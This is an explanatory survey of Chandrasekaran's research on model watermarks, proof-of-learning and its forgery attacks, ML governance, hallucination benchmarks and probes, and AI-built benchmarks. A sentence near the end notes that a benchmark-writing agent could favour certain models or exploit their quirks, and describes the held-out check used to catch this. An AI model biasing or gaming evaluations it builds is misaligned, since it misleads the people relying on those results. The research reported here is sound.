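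The table shows the results when a copier had the watermarked model label its own training data and then trained a copy on those labels. The watermark columns show how much more often the copy gave the chosen label than a model without the watermark did.

| Task | Original's accuracy, ordinary watermark (%) | Original's accuracy, entangled watermark (%) | Ordinary watermark in the copy (%) | Entangled watermark in the copy (%) |
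|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03 | 98.91 | 0.31 | 65.68 |
| Clothing | 90.48 | 90.31 | 8.96 | 58.10 |
| Spoken words | 98.11 | 97.50 | 3.55 | 41.65 |
| Clothing, deeper network (ResNet) | 91.64 | 88.33 | 5.68 | 24.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82 | 85.41 | 7.83 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.11 | 53.85 | 8.31 | 21.55 |

The average loss of accuracy was 0.81 percentage points, but the deeper network for clothing lost 3.3 points. Results also varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation was 12.3 points, so a copy one standard deviation below the average would show the watermark only about 6% of the time. The owner would then need many more queries to prove that the model was copied.

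The watermark survived pruning, which removes rarely used neurons, until the copy's accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points. However, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the trigger and the settings can remove it. Whoever runs a stolen model could also filter out the owner's test inputs. One filter caught 99.9% of them but lowered the copy's accuracy by seven points, which some operators might accept. The method also requires training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data, and the team leaves open how to extend it to larger tasks without a serious loss of accuracy. Chandrasekaran's group has also found weaknesses in watermarks placed in AI-generated text rather than in the model.

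### Proving a training run

An owner has to plant a watermark during training, which changes the model. Proof-of-learning leaves training unchanged and relies on the history of the training run, which a thief of the finished model lacks. According to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), an owner could use this history to show a court that it trained a disputed model, and a company that pays others to do part of its training could use it to check that they did the work. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) names a regulator as another possible verifier.

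During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a digital fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this record so only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes a timestamp so nobody else can claim to have had it first.

The verifier begins with the starting parameters. A statistical test checks whether they look like the random numbers with which training normally starts. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own. Next, the verifier measures how far the parameters moved between successive checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves in each pass through the data. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint W_t, repeats the k training steps with the recorded batches and compares its own result W′ with the recorded one. It accepts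 the move if

d(W′, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance between sets of parameters and δ is the tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because graphics processors and their software introduce small random errors. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. It rose to 95.5% of that distance when they repeated the whole run from the same start with the same batches. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training and set δ above the error of an honest repetition but well below the distance between independently trained models.

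The main burden on the trainer is storage. Many engineers already save one checkpoint per pass, and the team found that errors were still acceptable at that spacing. For ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, 200 passes would take roughly 0.2 gigabytes. But saving so few checkpoints means more computation for the verifier, who repeats a share Qk/S of the training, where Q is the number of moves checked per pass, k is the number of steps between checkpoints and S is the number of steps in a pass. With one checkpoint per pass, k equals S, so checking even one move per pass means repeating the entire training. With ten checkpoints per pass, the same check repeats a tenth of the training, but storage rises to about 2 gigabytes. Checking five moves per pass at that spacing repeats half the training.

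Verification also reduces privacy, because the verifier needs the data for every step it repeats. The team calculates the expected share of the dataset it sees over E passes as 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E, where Qk/S is the share of steps repeated in each pass. Repeating a tenth of the steps over 200 passes would expose practically every training example.

The scheme's security rested on experiments and on a partly conjectural argument that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training. Zhang and colleagues published a counterexample in 2021. Chandrasekaran and his six co-authors on the original paper then examined the scheme more fully with Congyu Fang. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) report that the earlier attack worked only against weak settings, which a verifier could easily tighten. But they also found attacks that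 work across different settings and need a fraction of the computation. They conclude that nobody can currently prove such a verification scheme secure.

Fixing the scheme would require a much better understanding of the noise in training. The original scheme uses one fixed tolerance, although the size of honest errors changes during a run. Fang and colleagues prove that each step has a tightest tolerance that still accepts a given share of honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it. In their tests, a tolerance that varied with the size of each update stopped all the attacks known at the time, but it isn't guaranteed to stop new ones. The verifier would also need to check steps whose correctness guarantees that the rest are correct, and the largest updates don't meet that condition.

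Knowing the final parameters might also give a forger a shortcut to a fully valid record. No one has proved otherwise, but the evidence here is more encouraging. Independent runs of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random choices ended about 71 units apart, which is more than the length of the parameter vector itself (about 55), so a thief is very unlikely to arrive at the same parameters by retraining. The team also tried and failed to build a valid record that ended at a stolen model. They recommend relying more on cryptography, for instance by making the trainer commit to its data in advance without publishing it. Full cryptographic proofs of training, like those of Eisenhofer and colleagues, avoid the problem of tolerance because they verify an exact computation, but they are hard to scale to large models.

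### Who has to prove what to whom

Proof-of-learning can't show that an extracted model came from the original, because the copy has different parameters and its own training history. Showing this requires a watermark or similar evidence. The survey *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) places proof-of-learning and watermarking in a wider scheme. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge". The five student authors contributed equally and are listed alphabetically.

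The survey defines governance as balancing the benefits of machine learning against its risks, and distinguishes the parties by their roles. They include the people who use a model, its owner, the engineers who build it, whoever collects the data, and a regulator or other trusted arbitrator. Ownership comes first in the scheme, because nobody can hold a company responsible for a model without establishing that the model belongs to it. Accountability then means working out who is responsible for a failure, and assurance means giving evidence beforehand that the system meets its requirements. The parties owe each other different kinds of evidence:

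| Who provides evidence | To whom | Of what | Possible means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Arbitrator | Another party's model is a copy | Watermark |
| Model owner | Arbitrator | The owner trained the model | Proof-of-learning |
| Model owner | Regulator | The model meets privacy or fairness rules | Audit of code and logs |
| Data collector | Model owner and regulator | The data came from sound sources | Standard documentation |
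| Service provider | User | The answer came from the advertised model | Cryptographically verified computation |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat these relationships as a game in which each party has its own aims. In their example, a regulator limits how much a model may depend on any one person's data and how differently it may treat two groups. The owner commissions two builders, who compete for accuracy without seeing each other's choices. The regulator then tests the winning model, imposes fines or grants rewards, and can change the rules for the next round. The example shows why privacy, fairness and accuracy need to be studied together, but the survey does not calculate what the parties would do.

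Watermarks and proof-of-learning help an owner who wants to claim a model. They are much less useful when a model has done harm and its owner wants to disown it, because the owner can withhold the trigger and the training record. A regulator could address this by requiring companies to register such evidence before release. The survey also counts proof-of-learning as a means of assurance, but the survey appeared a year before Fang and colleagues showed how weak the checks were.

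What an auditor can verify therefore depends on access. The survey distinguishes internal audits, in which the auditor can see code and logs, from external ones, in which the auditor can only query the model. With SISA training, for example, an internal auditor can read the deletion code, while an external one must rely on membership inference, which produces many false alarms. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that a model should never be separated from its logs. But the logs may contain sensitive information, and they found little academic research on how to keep them.

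## Testing what language models can do and where they fail

At Microsoft Research, Chandrasekaran turned to language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Besides "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", he and his co-authors, mostly from Microsoft, published three papers in 2023 on why language models get facts wrong and how to detect or reduce such errors. Researchers call such made-up content hallucination.

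Two of the papers treat a factual question as a constraint satisfaction problem, a set of conditions that a correct answer must meet. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) pairs each group of words that states a condition with a check that gives 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is wrong if any check gives 0. Suppose someone asks for a book that Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, published in 1940, meets the condition on the author but fails the one on the date. The method can therefore record both that the answer is wrong and which condition it fails.

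### Book lists with conditions

*KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in a test of 12,989 queries about the books of 611 authors. A typical query asks for all the books by Toni Morrison that first appeared between 1970 and 1980. Every query names an author, and the other conditions concern the year of publication, the first or last letter of the title, its number of words, or whether it contains the name of a person or a city. The team took the authors from Wikidata and most of the book data from Open Library, two public databases, so a program can check the answers.

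They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the queries in three main ways. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, it listed the author's books and then filtered its own list. In the third, it received the full list in the prompt and only had to filter it, which imitates a chatbot with a perfect search engine. In the table, the first three columns of figures break down the titles in an average answer. Completeness is the share of the correct books that the model found, and the last column gives the share of queries answered with no errors or omissions.

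| Model and condition | Not by the author (%) | By the author, condition met (%) | By the author, condition not met (%) | Completeness (%) | Fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from memory | 26 | 51 | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-4, own list first | 33 | 49 | 19 | 26 | 8 |
| GPT-4, list supplied | 0 | 78 | 21 | 70 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, from memory | 20 | 44 | 36 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, own list first | 44 | 26 | 30 | 16 | 2 |
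| GPT-3.5, list supplied | 0 | 68 | 32 | 47 | 15 |

Giving the models a list of the author's books stopped them from naming books by other people, but GPT-4 still got fewer than a third of the queries fully right. Asking GPT-4 to write its own list first produced worse results, because 42% of the titles on it were not by the author and the filtering did not remove enough of them. Abdin and colleagues call these titles irrelevant rather than invented, because some may be real books by someone else. They write that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in every score, but it named more irrelevant books when working from memory, 26% against 20%.

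With the list supplied, 79% of the titles GPT-4 returned met a condition on the first letter, but only 31% met one on the last letter. The team suggests that a model writing a title token by token has to plan ahead to end on a given letter. That explains errors in producing titles from memory better than errors in filtering a list already in the prompt. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when asked about the last letter of a single title, so much of the difficulty came from applying the check to a whole list.

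Some of the high scores mean little. For titles that must not contain a city name, 93% of GPT-4's answers met the condition with the list supplied. But on average about 92% of an author's books meet it anyway, so a model that copied out the entire list would have scored about the same. For titles that must contain a city name, where only about 8% of the books qualify, GPT-4's 66% is much better evidence of filtering. The paper measures this by constrainedness,

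κ = 1 − S/N,

where N is the number of books by the author and S the number that meet the condition. A high κ usually went with worse answers, though for city names and last letters the reverse was true.

GPT-4 named far more irrelevant books for obscure authors than for moderately known ones, but greater fame beyond that did not help. Fame also did not clearly improve how well the answers met the other conditions. More training data about an author may therefore help a model recall the books but not filter them.

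The scoring was lenient, accepting partial titles, small spelling differences, and titles that were one word too long or too short. Gaps in the book data lowered the scores, but a manual check suggested that they affected fewer than 5% of the GPT-4 queries. The team did not let the models write code, which could have applied some of the conditions to a supplied list without error. The results therefore describe what two models from 2023 could do without tools, and are no guide to how a current system with search and programming tools would perform.

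### Signs of an error inside the model

*KITAB* finds errors by comparing answers with a database. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to predict errors without a database, using the model's internal workings. In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention updates a token's representation with information from earlier tokens, and numbers called attention weights set how much comes from each. Each layer has several of these mechanisms, called heads, running in parallel.

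The team asked the model questions such as what year a named basketball player was born. They measured how much information flowed from the player's name to the last token before the answer, from which the model predicts its next word. The answer was wrong more often when little information flowed from the name.

They turned this finding into a predictor called SAT Probe. For every head in every layer, it takes the largest attention weight on any token of the condition. In the biggest model they used, Llama-2 70B, 80 layers of 64 heads give 5,120 numbers. The estimated probability that the answer meets the condition is

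P = σ(w · A + b),

where A is the list of attention weights and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The team fitted w and b on some of the queries, using answers already marked right or wrong, and tested the probe on the rest. For a query with two conditions, they multiplied the two probabilities.

They ran the probe on three sizes of Llama-2, an open model family from Meta, with over 40,000 prompts in ten datasets. The obvious alternative to the probe is the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. The scores below are AUROC values for the 70B model. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

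| Query | Correct answers (%) | Confidence | Attention | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's year of birth | 66 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 38 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 44 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 46 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 69 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
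| Organisation's headquarters | 66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Book by author and year | 17 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Nobel laureate by city of birth | 21 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Word by first and last letter | 36 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Confidence predicted errors better on five of the ten datasets and attention on four. Combining them gave the best or joint best result on seven, which suggests that they detect partly different errors. Confidence is much easier to obtain but gives only one figure for the whole answer. The main reasons to use the probe are that it can identify which of two conditions the answer probably fails and that it can run before the model has finished computing. On most datasets, the team could stop the two smaller models about halfway through with little loss of accuracy.

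The attention weights also predicted how well known a player was, with a correlation of at least 0.65, so the probe might have been measuring fame. But for the 70B model, the probe beat a predictor based on fame in all four datasets where the team could compare them, though by only 0.01 for football teams. A single probe trained on all the one-condition datasets together did less well, scoring 0.71 on football teams, compared with 0.76 for fame alone.

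Using the probe requires access to the model's internals and knowing which words state the conditions. The experiments also don't show that weak attention causes the errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether changing the attention would correct an answer.

### Practising on a task that a program can mark

Training a model to hallucinate less is hard because each training step requires judging whether the output is accurate. If a model summarises a meeting and mentions a "fixed liability response", a simple program can't tell whether anyone used the term, and asking people or another language model at every step is slow and expensive. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023), Jones, Palangi and six colleagues, including Chandrasekaran, therefore trained on an artificial task and tested whether the improvement carried over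 to realistic ones.

In the artificial task, the model receives a list of random names and must return, for example, the first five whose first name starts with E, in order. Any name not on the list is a hallucination, which a program can spot immediately. The task was also hard enough for the models to learn from it. Before training, the two models in the study, Orca and Vicuna, gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time and kept to names on the list less than 17% of the time.

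The team compared two ways of training. The first changes all of the model's parameters. The second keeps the parameters fixed and adds a string of numbers to the end of the system message, the standing instruction that precedes every request. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers, which have the same form as the model's representations of words but need not correspond to any actual words.

A model can learn the wrong lesson from such a narrow task. Correct answers in the names task never contain a line break, so the model may learn to avoid line breaks altogether and cut off a report that needs them. To prevent this, the team added 50,000 ordinary prompts on which the model's answers should stay the same, and minimised

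α × (error on the names task) + (1 − α) × (change in the ordinary answers),

with α set to 0.5.

They then tested the models on answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. Each prompt contained all the necessary information. GPT-4 judged the outputs, counting any unsupported detail as a hallucination. With the new system message, Orca's average hallucination rate fell from 25.8% to 18.3%, and Vicuna's from 35.9% to 33.4%.

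Most of Orca's improvement came from the clinical reports, where its rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. On the other two tasks it fell by only about two points. Vicuna's rate on meeting summaries rose slightly, from 31.4% to 33.3%. Changing all the parameters worked better on the names task but often made results worse elsewhere, and raised Orca's average rate to over 31%.

A model could also lower its hallucination rate by writing less. In the clinical reports, a separate program counted the medical terms that appeared in the conversation (supported) and those that did not (unsupported). Orca's unsupported terms fell by 19% and its supported terms by only 1%, which suggests a real improvement. Vicuna's unsupported terms fell by 32%, but its supported terms also fell by 15%, so part of its gain came from leaving things out. Jones and colleagues do not know which features of a practice task make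 the improvement carry over to other tasks. They had first tried reversing sentences and interleaving their words as practice tasks, but the resulting mistakes did not look like hallucinations.

### Comparing models by skill

An average score can hide differences between models and between types of question. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in 12 existing benchmarks with about 46,000 questions, many of which include an image.

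A chemistry question may depend on reading a graph, so sorting questions by subject would miss much of what they test. The team had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to every question and name the skill used in each step, from broad ("visual recognition") to narrow ("treble clef recognition"). They then grouped questions that need the same skill across benchmarks, which gave 278 groups of at least 100 questions. GPT-4o only labelled the questions, so any model's results can be sorted by skill.

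The team had three other models check the labels, with unrelated skills mixed in to catch a checker that approved everything. The checkers judged 94.1% of the labels relevant, and people who reviewed a smaller sample judged 95.7% relevant. The labels were about as good for questions that GPT-4o got wrong, which matters because a benchmark needs questions that some models fail.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall scores within 0.4% of one another, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o led by 16.7% at identifying traffic signals.

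These are the widest gaps among hundreds of groups, so chance has probably exaggerated them. With 100 questions, a model's score has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The team's best evidence that the differences are real is a test that sent each question to whichever model did best on the relevant skills in the remaining questions. This raised accuracy by about 3% over using any one model. The scores for each skill also had correlations of at least 0.79 between the mostly visual benchmarks and a text-only one. To choose models this way for new questions, though, a company would first need to identify the skills each question requires, which the study did by having GPT-4o write a full solution.

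A low score on one skill may also reflect weakness in another skill that the same questions require. To separate the two, Moayeri and colleagues turned single steps of the solutions into short questions, such as which notes appear in a piece of sheet music, and asked each one five times. Contradictory answers, at least one of which must be wrong, were more common for skills with low scores, with a correlation of −0.675.

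### Building new tests with AI agents

Existing benchmarks soon become too easy, and new ones take people a long time to write. Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024), in *BenchAgents*, divided the work of writing a benchmark among four AI agents, all running on GPT-4o. Their example benchmark tests whether a model can find a meeting time that suits everyone.

1. **Planning.** The first agent proposes what should vary (two to ten participants, one to seven days) and which conditions a solution must meet, such as the length of the meeting or a break before and after it.
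2. **Generation.** The second writes a program that draws values from these ranges and turns them into questions.
3. **Verification.** The third checks that each question is clear, complete and consistent, and that it has a solution. For calendars, ordinary code can search for a free slot.
4. **Evaluation.** The fourth writes the code or instructions that mark each condition in a model's answer as met or not.

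Human developers review and edit the plan and the code throughout the process. The team made two benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, one on calendars and one on writing long texts to detailed specifications, such as which topic a particular paragraph must cover.

The calendar questions passed each of the four checks more often than the writing tasks did. The gap was widest on whether a solution existed. About 93% of the calendar questions passed that check, compared with 73% of the writing tasks, which sometimes contained contradictory demands. The team discarded the failures, but on 50 writing tasks, the agent's judgment of feasibility matched that of human reviewers only 76% of the time. Some impossible tasks probably remained in the benchmark and would unfairly lower a model's score.

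Butt and colleagues tested seven leading models of 2024. The models usually met many of the conditions but met all of them much less often, and they did worse as the number of conditions grew. Most recognised fewer than 40% of the calendar problems that had no solution. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, recognised about 70%, but it also sometimes wrongly labelled solvable problems as unsolvable. GPT-4o generated the writing tasks, marked the answers and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the comparison. The researchers point out that the method allows each agent to use a different model.

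More recent systems need less human help. Bouzenia and Pradel's *BenchMeUp* (2026) builds software engineering benchmarks from a plain-language description, taking an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 per problem. They checked 198 of the results and found that 180 met all their criteria, compared with 10 of 200 from Codex, a general coding agent. They still advise checking that a problem is valid as well as that it runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that can create a whole benchmark from one sentence about what to measure. The agent sees how other models do on its drafts, and could favor those models or exploit their quirks, so the system also tests the benchmark on models whose results the agent never sees.

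### Translating old software with proof

Researchers can sometimes prove that computer code written by a language model is correct, instead of testing it on examples. Chandrasekaran is a co-investigator on a project that aims to do this, led by his former doctoral adviser Somesh Jha. According to the Grainger College of Engineering's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA gave the team $5 million to translate old programs from C into Rust.

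C lets a program write past the end of a block of memory or use memory it has already released, and attackers exploit these mistakes. Rust is designed to prevent them, but rewriting aircraft or operating system software by hand would take too long. The project combines language models with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. A translation from C to Rust must remove the memory errors and keep the original program's essential behaviour. The team plans to define the meaning of both languages precisely enough for its tools to certify that a translation does this.

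Chandrasekaran said his university's strength was "combining advances in machine learning with rigorous security and verification methods", which he said would help it build AI tools that are powerful and trustworthy. He hoped the tools would make secure software easier to develop in healthcare and finance as well as defence. His colleague Alvin Cheung was more cautious, saying that the team had already used the approach in several other areas but that translating C to Rust was still "a complex and unsolved problem".
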